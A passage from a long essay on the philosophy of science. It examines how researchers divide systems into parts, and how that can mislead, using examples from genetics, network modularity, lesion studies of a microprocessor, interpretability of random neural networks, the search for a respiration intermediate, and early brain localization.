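Sometimes a property looks aggregative when people divide the system in one way but not when they divide it in another. Suppose two genes each come in two variants, A or a and B or b. In one population, half the chromosomes carry AB and half carry ab. In a second, half carry Ab and half carry aB. Each variant has a frequency of 50% in both populations, so a biologist who treats the genes as separate parts will predict that each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the eggs and sperm in both. But if the genes lie very close together on the chromosome, nearly all the eggs and sperm in the first population will carry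 AB or ab, and nearly all those in the second will carry Ab or aB, as a biologist who counts whole chromosomes would predict.

Counting chromosomes doesn't always work either. Suppose the two genes are on different chromosomes, and a population starts with equal numbers of AABB and aabb individuals. Half of their eggs and sperm carry A with B. With random mating, that share falls to 37.5% in the next generation and 31.25% in the one after. Each generation halves the remaining distance to 25%, the share expected if the chromosomes were fully shuffled. The old combinations persist for several generations because two chromosomes inherited from the same parent have an even chance of being passed on together.

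Biologists have a strong reason to treat genes as separate parts anyway. Wimsatt adapts a table by the geneticist Richard Lewontin that gives the number of equations a biologist must solve together to predict how one gene will evolve alongside others. In Wimsatt's version, every gene has two variants, and each row adds an assumption to those above it.

| Assumption added | Equations for 5 genes | Equations for 10 genes |
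|---|---|---|
| **None** | 527 | 524,799 |
| **Eggs and sperm unite at random** | 31 | 1,023 |
| **Variants of different genes occur together only by chance** | 5 | 10 |
| **No epistasis** | 1 | 1 |

Epistasis is interaction between genes that makes their joint effect differ from the sum of their separate effects. With ten genes, making three assumptions reduces half a million equations to one, whether or not the assumptions are true.

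Wimsatt argues that people come to regard the division that best meets the four conditions as the natural one and its parts as the real units. This is often sensible, because such a division gives simpler laws that depend less on context. The mistake, which Wimsatt calls a functional localization fallacy, is to then conclude that nothing else matters, as in the claims that genes are the only units of selection or that the mind is nothing but neural activity.

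The term also covers the simpler mistake of crediting one part with something the whole system does. A spark plug ignites fuel, so if a mechanic removes one, some of the fuel doesn't burn and the rest of the engine sputters. It would be a mistake to infer from this that the plug's function is to suppress sputtering.

### Simplifying the surroundings first

In *Reductionism and its heuristics* (2006), Wimsatt explains why such mistakes tend to go in one direction. Anyone who studies a system has to draw a boundary around it and, because the world is too complicated to study in full, simplify. A reductionist, who explains a system by its parts and their interactions, cares most about what lies inside the boundary and so simplifies the outside first and more severely. A physiologist who treated an animal's insides as uniform and unchanging would have nothing left to study, but could easily treat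 the animal's cage that way.

Wimsatt first listed nine of the resulting biases in a 1980 paper on natural selection. The examples below about fitness, iron and behaviourism are Wimsatt's, and the others are simple illustrations.

| Bias | What researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Descriptive localization** | Describe a relation as if it belonged to one thing | Calling a gene fit, though fitness depends on the environment |
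| **Meaning reductionism** | Assume that only discoveries about smaller parts change what a word means | Holding that the structure of DNA changed the meaning of "gene", but that finding iron in haemoglobin didn't change the meaning of "iron" |
| **Interface determinism** | Assume that only what crosses the system's boundary matters | Studying an animal only through stimuli and responses, as behaviourists did |
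| **Modelling localization** | Look for a mechanism inside the system and not between systems | Explaining a firm's losses by its departments and ignoring its competitors |
| **Contextual simplification** | Simplify the surroundings before the system | Modelling a deer in detail but its forest as uniform |
| **Generalization** | Improve a model by adding only internal detail | Adding age groups to a failed model of a fish population, but keeping the food supply constant |
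| **Focused observation** | Don't record the surroundings | Recording a mouse's brain activity but not the noise in the room |
| **Environmental control** | Hold the surroundings constant and so miss their effects | Comparing two crops at one temperature |
| **Locality of testing** | Test a theory only under small changes or in the laboratory | Testing a theory of fly behaviour only on laboratory-bred flies |

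Keeping the environment constant is good experimental practice, but it can hide an interaction. Suppose one variety of wheat grows to 80 cm at any temperature, while another grows to 70 cm at 15 degrees and 90 cm at 25 degrees. An agronomist who keeps the greenhouse at 15 degrees will find that the first variety is 10 cm taller and may attribute the difference to genes alone. At 25 degrees, the first variety would be 10 cm shorter. The experiment is accurate, but because it was done at only one temperature, it can't show that the effect of the genes depends on temperature.

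Wimsatt's longer 2006 list also includes a bias that filters which systems get studied instead of imposing structure on them. Researchers look for systems that behave regularly and are easy to control, and these may be unusually insensitive to their surroundings. Gregor Mendel, whose experiments with peas founded genetics, chose 7 traits out of 22, preferring ones that stayed relatively constant. Wimsatt suspects that Mendel unintentionally excluded traits with strong epistasis, or interaction between genes. If so, the parts Mendel found were real, but the traits he studied were unrepresentative.

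To counter the reductionist biases, Wimsatt recommends drawing the boundary somewhere else, repeating the analysis and comparing the results. This can expose an interaction that the old boundary hid, although researchers may have no obvious alternative boundary to try.

### Group selection without groups

The 1980 list came out of a controversy over group selection, the idea that natural selection can act between groups as well as between individuals. Altruism is the usual example. An altruist may leave fewer offspring than a selfish neighbour, but a group with many altruists may do better than a group with few.

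Suppose one group is 80% altruists and another is 20%, and the more altruistic group sends out twice as many migrants. If migrants from different groups don't mix before they settle, they found two new groups with 80% altruists for every one with 20%. The groups still differ, so selection between groups can continue. Modellers commonly assumed instead that all migrants enter a single "migrant pool", from which the founders of each new group are drawn at random. In this example the pool is 60% altruists, so every new group will have about 60%, apart from chance variation. A successful group then affects the makeup of all new groups equally, instead of founding groups like itself.

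According to Wimsatt, modellers studying group selection made a simplification that was equivalent to assuming that groups did not exist. The assumption is harmless for many questions about genes and individuals, so modellers who worked at those levels had little reason to question it. Unsurprisingly, their models showed no significant effect of group selection. The models were a poor test of whether group selection is important in nature, though this doesn't show that it is. Biologists could easily have taken the result as evidence that evolution divides neatly into the fates of individuals, when the modellers had assumed that division from the start.

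### Modules in random networks

Wimsatt's examples are persuasive, but they depend on his own diagnosis of what went wrong. Researchers can test a method more strictly by applying it to a system whose structure they already know.

Networks are convenient for this, because a computer can build one without any modules in it. The usual measure of modularity is the *Q* that Clune and colleagues used on their evolved networks. Someone divides the nodes of a network into groups and calculates

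*Q* = Σ<sub>c</sub> [*L*<sub>c</sub>/*L* − (*d*<sub>c</sub>/2*L*)²].

Here *L* is the number of links in the network, *L*<sub>c</sub> is the number inside group *c*, and *d*<sub>c</sub> is the number of link ends at the group's nodes. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is roughly the share one would expect if the links were random but each node kept the same number of them. The modularity of the network is the highest *Q* that any grouping achieves.

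Two triangles joined by one link have seven links altogether. Each triangle has three links inside it and seven link ends, because two of its corners have two links and the third has three. So each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.179, and *Q* is about 0.36. Putting all six nodes into one group gives *Q* = 1 − 1 = 0.

A score of 0.36 therefore describes a network with two obvious parts. But *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) showed that a network can score higher without having any built-in parts. One of its examples has 200 nodes, and every pair has the same 2% chance of a link, which gives about 400 links. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal groups puts about 8 links inside each group. The best division typically puts about 36 links inside each group, which together make up 63% of all the links. Its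 *Q* is about 0.63 − 1/7 ≈ 0.49.

This happens because there are so many ways to divide the nodes, about 10¹⁶⁵ for seven groups. Links are a little denser in some places than in others by chance, and a computer that searches through enough groupings will find one that matches these chance clusters and so scores high. Guimerà and colleagues pointed out that researchers had been taking high scores as a sign that evolution favours modules, assuming without saying so that random networks score low.

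They recommended comparing a network with random ones, but some comparisons that seem fair nearly always favour modules. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, note that randomly assigning a real network's nodes to groups gives an expected score below zero. Against that baseline, the best grouping of almost any network will look impressive. A fair comparison uses the *best* grouping of random networks with similar numbers of nodes and links.

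More data can help here if it adds links per node, but adding nodes alone doesn't. McDiarmid and Skerman review proofs that, over a wide range, the modularity of a random network with an average of *k* links per node lies between two fixed multiples of 1/√*k*. (Guimerà and colleagues had estimated that it falls as *k* to the power −2/3.) Finding more links per node therefore lowers the score. But if *k* stays the same, the score doesn't shrink to zero as the network grows, so someone who maps ten times as many nodes can expect to find apparent modules in a random network just as before.

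The same result makes the experiments that penalized connections harder to interpret. Sparse random networks have a higher *Q* than dense ones, so a penalty on connections could raise *Q* partly by reducing the number of links. But sparseness alone wouldn't explain why the modules in Clune and colleagues' penalized networks often matched the two halves of the task.

Maximising *Q* can also hide real parts. Suppose the two joined triangles form a separate piece of a larger network. If the whole network has 24 links or fewer, the grouping with the highest *Q* splits the triangles. If it has 25 or more, that grouping puts them together, even though the additional links don't touch them. In general, the grouping with the highest *Q* never splits a separate piece with fewer than √(2*L*) links. In this case, mapping more of the network would make the result worse. So a method that finds modules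 in random networks doesn't necessarily overstate modularity everywhere, and researchers can't correct it by subtracting a small amount from every score.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip, the MOS 6502. It was the processor of the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's video game console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all of it. Engineers know what every part does. Registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them, and a decoder turns each instruction into signals that control the rest.

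Neuroscientists often study a brain region by observing what an animal or patient can no longer do after damage to it. Jonas and Kording did the same with the chip's transistors, disabling one at a time and checking which of three games still started. The games were Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and starting each one counted as a "behaviour" of the chip.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Transistors | Share |
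|---|---|---|
| **All three games still start** | 1,565 | 45% |
| **No game starts** | 1,560 | 44% |
| **One or two games fail** | 385 | 11% |

Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, even though each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any game may use. By the usual reasoning, a transistor that is necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other games looks like a Donkey Kong transistor. A neuroscientist who reasoned this way without knowing the design would have wrongly divided the chip into parts for different games.

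Other standard methods also gave misleading results. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to features of an image. Jonas and Kording show five such transistors, which they knew had no direct role in setting the brightness. They also reproduce an earlier analysis that sorted transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type. Correlations between pairs of transistors were so weak that the transistors seemed independent, but a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting the activity of larger groups.

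Some results were partly right. Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of one signal helps predict another, correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. For Pitfall, though, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns. Two matched the chip's clock signals, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

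Jonas and Kording showed that methods of analysis can give the wrong parts for a system that has real ones. They didn't show that an indivisible system can look divisible, because a designed chip is about as decomposable as a complex object can be. Someone who counted the chip as decomposable because of its Donkey Kong transistors would be right for the wrong reason. Similarly, a survey of science could be about right on how many systems are decomposable even if many of the parts it listed were spurious.

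The experiment was also a difficult test for lesion studies, because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording accept that the lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but add that neuroscientists can seldom get a brain to do only one thing. They also grant that a large mammal's brain has far more specialised regions than the chip, so damage to one region is more likely to reveal something about what that region does. Overall, they still see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

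### Damaging two things at once

Part of the problem may be that Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time. Suppose two wires run side by side from a battery to a lamp, and either is enough to light it. Cutting either wire alone has no effect, so an experimenter who cuts and repairs them in turn will conclude that both are useless. Repeating the experiment will only make the experimenter more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

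Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested whether damaging parts in combination reveals more about a system than damaging them one at a time. They used a small artificial network that had learned to play Space Invaders moderately well, averaging 337 points against 148 for random play. They first removed each neuron and each connection separately. Removing neuron 0, along with all 11 of its connections, hardly changed the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other single part. Perhaps losing that connection makes the neuron send the wrong signals, which does more harm than sending none.

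They then removed many combinations of parts and gave each part a Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint reward fairly. A part's value is how much the result improves when that part is added, averaged over many random orders of adding the parts. With the lamp, the first wire added lights it and the second changes nothing, so each wire gets a value of ½. In the game-playing network, neuron 0 came out as the most influential. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a few pairs of parts where damaging one spoiled the network's play and damaging the other as well restored it, an interaction that can't be discovered by damaging one part at a time.

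A Shapley value is still a single number for each part, so giving each wire ½ doesn't show that the wires are substitutes. Calculating Shapley values also takes much more work. The chip has 3,510 transistors to disable singly but more than six million pairs, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional part. Even for their small network, Fakhar and Hilgetag tested only a sample of combinations. Researchers who damage one part at a time therefore often do so because testing combinations would take too much work, which is close to Simon's point about the limits of memory and computation.

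Recording activity instead of damaging parts doesn't avoid the difficulty. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, found that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to how much it contributes.

### Which errors more data would correct

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis picked out spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, 50,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

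*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in research on how AI systems work. Several popular methods give plausible explanations of artificial neural networks that have random connection strengths and so have learned nothing. In one demonstration, a simple program used the internal activity of a language model with random connection strengths to predict, better than chance, whether a film review was positive. The model's activity preserved enough information from the review's words for the program to use, so the program's success doesn't show that the model had a part for judging reviews.

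The paper distinguishes estimation errors from non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well. More observations, or a correction for the number of tests, will deal with a chance correlation like the salmon's, but they won't help to choose between explanations that predict the same observations.

By this standard, more data of the same kind would correct relatively few of the errors in this section. It would remove chance correlations, and it would fill in the missing links in networks that look modular only because their maps are incomplete, as Takemoto suspects of the early metabolic networks. But the agronomist needs to grow wheat at a second temperature, because more wheat grown at 15 degrees would leave the error in place. The group-selection modellers needed a different assumption about migrants. Jonas and Kording already had the state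 of every transistor at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes for each second of the simulation, so more recordings of the same three games would have added little.

The remedy depends on why the explanations fit equally well. If the data don't constrain the explanation enough, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting which kinds of explanation researchers accept, for example by preferring simpler ones. That is risky when the question is whether a system has simple parts, because the restriction may make it look as if it does. If several parts of the system, like the two wires, can each produce the same behaviour, the paper recommends more targeted experiments. Comparing the results with those from a random network is a useful check in both cases.

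### Fallible methods and their defenders

Wimsatt's *Reductionism and its heuristics* treats decomposition as a heuristic, a method that takes less effort than the alternatives but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Its errors are systematic, so researchers can keep using it and learn when to expect errors and check for them.

Bechtel and Richardson defend decomposition and localization on similar grounds. In their account, researchers often begin by assigning a function to a single part. If that fails, they divide the function among several parts, and later add the interactions the simpler model left out. The early failures are useful because they show researchers where to look for those interactions.

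In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), the philosopher of neuroscience Mazviita Chirimuuta agrees that neuroscientists have to simplify but warns against mistaking the simplified picture for the brain itself. A simple model may help people predict or control what a brain does in certain conditions without showing that the brain is simple. *Lost in translation* argues that people prefer to explain biology with a few causes in sequence, partly because machines work that way and partly because nobody can think through a model with a thousand causes.

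The two views are compatible, since one is mainly about how research should proceed and the other about what its success proves. But Bechtel and Richardson's defence is convincing only where a wrong division leads to a visible failure. Someone who believed that certain transistors served only Donkey Kong could discover the mistake by running a fourth game that also needed some of them. Group-selection modellers were less likely to discover their mistake from their own results, because modellers who leave out lasting differences between groups will keep finding that groups hardly matter. The biologist Michael Wade exposed the errors in 1978 when he reviewed the models' assumptions.

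## The search for a chemical intermediate in cell respiration

Even when dividing a problem wrongly leads to a visible failure, researchers can take years to work out what has failed. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, biochemists looked for a substance they thought cells must use to capture energy from respiration. They never found it, because it does not exist. They had good reason to expect one, since taking cells apart had recently solved a very similar problem.

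### Charging the cell's batteries

Cells power most of their work with adenosine triphosphate, or ATP, a small molecule with three phosphate groups in a row. Splitting off the last phosphate leaves adenosine diphosphate (ADP) and a loose phosphate, and releases energy that a cell can use to contract a muscle, build a protein or copy its DNA. Rejoining ADP and phosphate takes energy, which animals get from food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012) compares ATP to a universal battery. Biochemists wanted to know how cells recharge it.

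Biochemists already understood one way that cells make ATP. In glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar without oxygen, the cell makes an energy-rich compound that passes a phosphate to ADP, turning it into ATP. But glycolysis captures only a little of the energy in food. Animal cells get most of their ATP from respiration, which uses oxygen and takes place in mitochondria. A series of proteins and other molecules in the inner of the mitochondrion's two membranes, called the respiratory chain, passes electrons from partly broken-down food to oxygen. This releases energy, and by the 1950s biochemists knew that the cell somehow uses it to make ATP. They called the process oxidative phosphorylation.

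### What broken yeast could do

In the late nineteenth century, many biologists believed that only living cells could turn sugar into alcohol. In 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner accidentally produced fermentation in juice extracted from yeast cells. Bechtel's *Building Interlevel Theories* describes how biochemists then broke the process into steps. Buchner attributed fermentation to a single enzyme, an explanation that soon proved too simple. Over the next four decades, researchers worked out a sequence of reactions, first in yeast juice and then in muscle extracts, where glycolysis turned out to be nearly identical. They could add a suspected intermediate to the juice and see whether it fermented, or poison one step and see what accumulated.

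Even in this success, breaking cells open misled researchers for years. In the 1900s Arthur Harden and William Young found that phosphate added to yeast juice ended up in hexosediphosphate, a sugar with two phosphates attached. This compound is an intermediate in fermentation, but they concluded that it was a by-product because it fermented very slowly in the juice, and researchers assumed that a true intermediate must ferment at least as fast as sugar itself. It fermented slowly because making the juice had destroyed crucial enzymes. A rival scheme from 1914 included methylglyoxal, which failed the same test. Its supporters wrongly blamed the artificial conditions of the experiment, and the scheme remained popular for about twenty years, until Gustav Embden proposed a sequence in which the intermediates carried phosphates.

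Because the lost enzymes were molecules, a biochemist could hope to preserve them with a gentler method or add them back later. But respiration depended on something that wasn't a molecule and that no one could isolate.

### A compound or a difference

In 1953 the biochemist E. C. Slater suggested that respiration makes ATP much as glycolysis does. *A possible history of the field*, a chapter based on interviews with 34 researchers in 1979 and 1980, includes one account of how the idea arose. A biochemist who had found an energy-rich intermediate in glycolysis described it to a colleague over lunch, and the colleague immediately asked why oxidative phosphorylation should not work the same way.

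Slater's hypothesis had three steps:

1. The respiratory chain uses energy from food to make an energy-rich intermediate, X.
2. X picks up a phosphate.
3. X passes the phosphate to ADP, which becomes ATP, and is then free to be used again.

No one knew what the intermediate, X, was, but if it was a molecule, someone should have been able to isolate it. One interviewee remembered the research as a game of "spot the missing factor". Everyone expected that adding the right substance would make the process work in solution, as it had for glycolysis.

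In 1961 the British biochemist Peter Mitchell proposed a mechanism without X. According to Mitchell, the respiratory chain moves protons, which are hydrogen atoms without their electrons, from one side of the inner membrane to the other. Few leak back, so protons become more concentrated on one side, and their charge creates a voltage across the membrane. The energy stored in this gradient drives an enzyme in the membrane, the ATPase, to make ATP. A hydroelectric scheme works similarly when pumps fill a reservoir and the water later runs down through turbines.

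On this account, a difference between the two sides of a membrane links respiration to ATP production. Tearing the membrane open lets the fluids mix and removes the difference, even if every enzyme survives. The broken mitochondria may still use oxygen, but they can't make ATP. Someone who shreds a tyre to find out what holds up a bicycle can likewise recover all the rubber but not the air pressure.

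Bechtel's *Biological Mechanisms* uses the biochemists who followed Slater as an example of people looking for the wrong kind of operation. Bechtel adds that physically taking a system apart can disrupt an operation that depends on other components. Researchers may notice the disruption only when they compare the isolated part with the original system.

### Seventeen discoveries

Between 1956 and 1972, researchers published at least seventeen claims to have isolated the intermediate, about one a year. None survived closer inspection, as Scorzato reports in *The oxidative phosphorylation controversy in the light of epistemic complexity*, using a count by the historian Douglas Allchin.

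One of the best-known claims came from the American biochemist Paul Boyer in 1963. Boyer had found phosphohistidine, an amino acid with a phosphate attached, and took it for the missing intermediate. It was actually an intermediate in an enzyme of the citric acid cycle, an earlier stage in the breakdown of food, and a memoir of Boyer from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) lists it among his discoveries in that role.

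Other claims had weaker evidence. Several interviewees in *A possible history of the field* recalled a laboratory director who announced a discovery at a conference and later retracted it because the researcher responsible could not repeat the results under supervision. Another interviewee had spent most of three years on an enzyme that was supposed to make ATP in solution with part of the respiratory chain. The enzyme never showed the specific interaction that other laboratories had reported.

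These failures didn't refute Slater's hypothesis, because anyone who still believed in X could assume, for example, that it was too scarce or too unstable to isolate by the methods tried so far. One researcher compared the search to "looking through a haystack for something without knowing what it is". Not knowing what to look for was a reasonable explanation for not finding X, but it also meant that no failed search could show that X did not exist.

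### Evidence that both sides could explain

Few biochemists took Mitchell's alternative seriously at first. One interviewee had heard from a collaborator who visited Mitchell and found him watching the needle of a pH meter, which measures acidity. The collaborator couldn't see the needle move, though Mitchell said it did, and went away thinking Mitchell was a bit mad. But in experiments published from 1965 onwards, Mitchell and Jennifer Moyle showed that respiring mitochondria do expel protons.

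In 1966, André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe published a more striking result from chloroplasts, the structures in which plants use light to make ATP. They kept isolated chloroplasts in an acid bath at pH 4 for 60 seconds, then raised the pH to 8, added ADP and phosphate, and waited 15 seconds (Huskey, 1999, *Photophosphorylation is Chemiosmotic*). The proton concentration is 10,000 times higher at pH 4 than at pH 8, so for a short time there were far more protons inside the chloroplasts' membranes than outside. The chloroplasts made ATP, although the whole experiment took place in the dark.

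Supporters of a chemical intermediate had an answer to this and to Mitchell's other evidence.

| Finding | Mitchell's explanation | Explanation with an intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| **Respiring mitochondria expel protons** | Respiration stores energy this way | The intermediate powers this as a side effect |
| **Chemicals called uncouplers stop ATP production but not respiration** | They let protons leak through the membrane | They destroy the intermediate |
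| **The process fails without an intact membrane** | No gradient can build up | The enzymes need the membrane for support |
| **The two sides of the membrane differ** | Protons must move in a definite direction | Side effects of the intermediate also need this difference |
| **Chloroplasts make ATP after an acid bath** | A gradient is enough to drive the process | This may not be how photosynthesis normally works |

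For anyone used to working with extracts, the failure without an intact membrane was probably the most important warning. But it was reasonable to reply that an enzyme that normally sits in a membrane may well stop working outside it. The history of fermentation also gave biochemists a reason to blame the extract, because Harden and Young had gone wrong by trusting a damaged one.

Slater weighed the two hypotheses in a 1971 review and listed eight problems for each. In resting mitochondria, no one had found the intermediate that his own hypothesis required or a membrane voltage large enough for Mitchell's. Slater admitted that his hypothesis took too little account of the fact that these reactions happen in membranes. He objected that Mitchell's did not explain why some uncouplers don't carry protons.

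Two of Slater's objections rest on the same estimate, that making a mole of ATP takes 17 kilocalories. The chemical hypothesis needed a compound that released an unlikely 17 kilocalories per mole when it broke down, and Mitchell's needed an unprecedented 370 millivolts across the membrane. Mitchell then believed that making each ATP molecule took two protons, and moving two moles of protons through 370 millivolts releases about 17 kilocalories. Biochemists now put the number of protons closer to four, which roughly halves the voltage required. So the objection to Mitchell's voltage depended partly on the number of protons per ATP, which he could change without giving up the mechanism.

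A year before Slater's table, the biochemist Efraim Racker published a similar "scoreboard", which Allchin reproduces in *The Super Bowl and the Ox-Phos Controversy*. Scorzato argues that biochemists had good reason to wait. In 1961 Mitchell's hypothesis required a whole new mechanism, while Slater's required one unknown compound and had a well-understood precedent. Each later result forced Slater's supporters to add another assumption, but most of the additions were small. This is a good defence of the researchers, but it also shows how a reasonable field can keep a wrong division of its problem for a long time, since no single failure was serious enough to make them abandon it.

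### Rebuilding the process

Racker's group took another approach and built a working system from purified parts. In 1971 they put respiratory enzymes and the ATPase into artificial vesicles, tiny closed bags of fatty membrane. When the researchers supplied ADP and phosphate, the vesicles made ATP.

Hinkle, Kim and Racker (1972), in *Ion transport and respiratory control in vesicles formed from cytochrome oxidase*, tested vesicles that contained just one respiratory enzyme. The vesicles still released protons as the enzyme worked. Adding uncouplers or other substances that help ions cross membranes made respiration three to five times as fast under some conditions. Mitchell's account would explain this, because an existing gradient makes it harder to pump more protons.

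These vesicles contained respiratory enzymes, so a supporter of X could still argue that the enzymes made it. In 1974 Racker and Walter Stoeckenius removed that possibility by replacing the respiratory enzymes with bacteriorhodopsin, a bacterial protein that pumps protons when light shines on it. They kept the ATPase from mitochondria, and the vesicles made ATP in the light.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this experiment could distinguish between the two hypotheses. In Mitchell's account, respiration produces a gradient, and the gradient produces ATP. In the rival account, respiration produces both a gradient and an intermediate, but only the intermediate produces ATP. If the rival account were right, a gradient from another source would produce no ATP. Racker and Stoeckenius supplied a gradient without respiration, and it produced ATP.

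Accounts differ on how much this one experiment settled. Allchin, in *How Do You Falsify a Question?*, credits a set of demonstrations instead of a single crucial test. Scorzato points out that someone could still have believed in X after 1974, but only by accepting that Mitchell's mechanism worked in vesicles, inventing a reason why it did not operate in mitochondria, and continuing to look for X. By the mid-1970s most biochemists had accepted Mitchell's account, and he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1978.

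### A better place to cut

This was a case of imposed structure. Everyone in the field knew that respiration produced ATP, so the system had not been overlooked. Researchers had divided it into chemical reactions that should work in solution, which led them to add a part that did not exist. Bechtel and Richardson's defence of decomposition assumes that failures will expose such errors. Here the failures began in the 1950s, but researchers explained them away until the 1970s.

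The years of searching had some value. One interviewee credited the chemical hypothesis with prompting a "masterful analysis" of the respiratory chain's components. The mechanism that replaced X is also a decomposition, into a proton pump, a closed membrane and an enzyme that makes ATP. Localization improved on Mitchell's first version, which attributed ATP production to the membrane as a whole. *An update of the chemiosmotic theory as suggested by possible proton currents* describes how Yasuo Kagawa and Racker traced ATP production in 1966 to small spheres that form part of the ATPase.

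Mitchell found the new division by building on the biochemistry of his time. Scholl and Nickelsen (2014), in *Discovery of causal mechanisms*, argue that he reached his hypothesis by transferring, recombining and reversing knowledge that biochemists already had.

The pump and the ATPase don't quite fit Simon's definition of near-decomposability, because the link between them is strong. Normally, respiration and ATP production rise and fall together. But the link is also narrow. The ATPase responds to the gradient regardless of what produced it, so a bacterial pump could replace the respiratory chain. Someone who looked only at the strength of the link might have concluded that the two processes couldn't be studied separately.

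White (2016) makes a more general argument of this kind in *Decomposing complexity*, a doctoral thesis that Bechtel helped to supervise. White contends that Bechtel and Richardson overstate how much feedback and nonlinearity hinder the study of biochemical pathways in parts. White thinks the test should be whether the "local causal laws" that govern each part stay the same when someone isolates it, rather than whether the system is nearly decomposable.

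An invented pathway shows the difference. One enzyme makes a substance at a rate of 12/(1 + *P*), where *P* is the amount already present, so the product slows its own production. Another enzyme removes the substance at a rate of *P*. The amount stops changing when 12/(1 + *P*) = *P*, which gives *P* = 3. The feedback is strong and nonlinear, but a biochemist who measured each enzyme separately could predict this result exactly. Now suppose that another protein in the living cell makes the first enzyme work at half speed. The amount then stops changing when 6/(1 + *P*) = *P*, which gives *P* = 2. The prediction fails because the first enzyme works differently in the cell than it did when measured separately, even though the feedback is no more complicated.

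White's test explains why Racker's reconstruction could succeed despite the strong link between respiration and ATP production, but it would have been hard to apply in 1955. When biochemists remove the ATPase from its membrane, it breaks ATP down instead of making it. This could mean that its local law has changed, or that the law always included the proton gradient and an experiment in solution tests it only with a gradient of zero. Researchers have to know which features of a part's surroundings matter to choose the right conditions for testing it, and Slater's supporters did not think the gradient was one of them.

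White argues that local laws in biochemical pathways are highly sensitive to context, so studying the parts in isolation may often be unwarranted. If he is right, feedback is a poor guide to which pathways are hard to divide, but such pathways could still be common.

### Failures that someone later corrected

We know that biochemists were wrong to look for X because they eventually found out how respiration makes ATP. If no one had proposed and tested a better mechanism, the seventeen claims might now look like slow progress on a difficult problem. Or researchers might have moved on, and few people would have had a reason to write the history. Known failures are therefore a selected sample too, probably one that favours cases in which another way of dividing the problem worked.

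Suppose researchers in 100 fields begin by dividing a system wrongly. In 50 of the fields a better division exists, and researchers find it in 30. In the other 50 no division works, and researchers solve the problem some other way in only two. If historians can recognise the original mistake only after someone solves the problem, they will know of 32 mistakes, and in 30 of them (94%) a better division replaced the wrong one. A historian who collected all 32 cases would conclude that researchers who divide a system wrongly nearly always find a better division, although none existed in half of the 100 fields.

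## Failed localizations in brain research and genetics

The search for X ended when researchers found a better place to divide respiration, but a wrong division can end in other ways, and brain researchers have been mixing them up for two centuries. A function assigned to the wrong part of a system may belong to a different part, or it may be spread over thousands of parts that each contribute a little. In both cases localization has failed, but people can still divide the system and study it piece by piece. Decomposition fails only if what each part does depends so heavily on all the others that there is no separate function to assign.

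### Skulls, pigeons and a man who lost his speech

Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall claimed that the brain is made up of separate organs, each for one mental faculty, such as pride, memory for words or love of one's offspring. He thought a large organ made the skull bulge, so an expert could read someone's character from the shape of their head. This became known as phrenology. Gall's evidence was mostly examples of people who had both a striking trait and the matching bump.

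The French physiologist Pierre Flourens tested the idea by removing parts of animals' brains and watching what the animals could no longer do. Bechtel's *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* describes the results, which Flourens published in 1824. In pigeons, the brain stem, the cerebellum and the cerebrum had different functions, though not the ones Gall had given them. Gall had placed the sexual instinct in the cerebellum, but animals without a cerebellum could no longer coordinate their movements. Within the cerebrum, Flourens found no special regions for perception, memory or problem solving. The damage seemed to depend on how much of it he removed, not where. He concluded that the cerebrum works as a whole, a view called holism.

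The view that the cerebrum works as an undivided whole lasted a few decades. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had understood speech but could say little except "tan", and found damage in the left frontal lobe. Other patients with the same difficulty had damage in the same region. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied weak electric currents to the brains of dogs and found that stimulating particular spots made particular muscles contract. By 1881 Hermann Munk had traced basic vision to the back of the brain.

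Flourens probably missed such regions partly because a pigeon's cerebrum is small and a lesion easily damages several regions at once. Broad measures of behaviour can also hide specialised parts. Suppose an animal uses ten cues to navigate a maze, each handled by a different brain region, and its score drops by a tenth for every cue it loses. Removing any three regions will lower the score by 30%. An experimenter who records only the score will find that only the amount of damage matters, even though each region has a different function. Testing the animal with one cue at a time would show which region handles which cue.

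The American psychologist Karl Lashley still held a partly holist view in 1950. He accepted that basic sensation and movement have their own regions, but thought that memory declined in proportion to how much of the rest of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was damaged. Researchers later recorded from single neurons in some of these supposedly general areas and found regions that respond to motion, colour, shape or particular objects.

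Flourens was right to reject Gall's division of the brain. But he then concluded that the cerebrum has no specialised parts, even though his experiments could have had the same results if it did. The holists had overlooked a divisible structure, which is roughly the reverse of the microprocessor study, where lesions seemed to reveal parts that the chip didn't have.

### The cortical column

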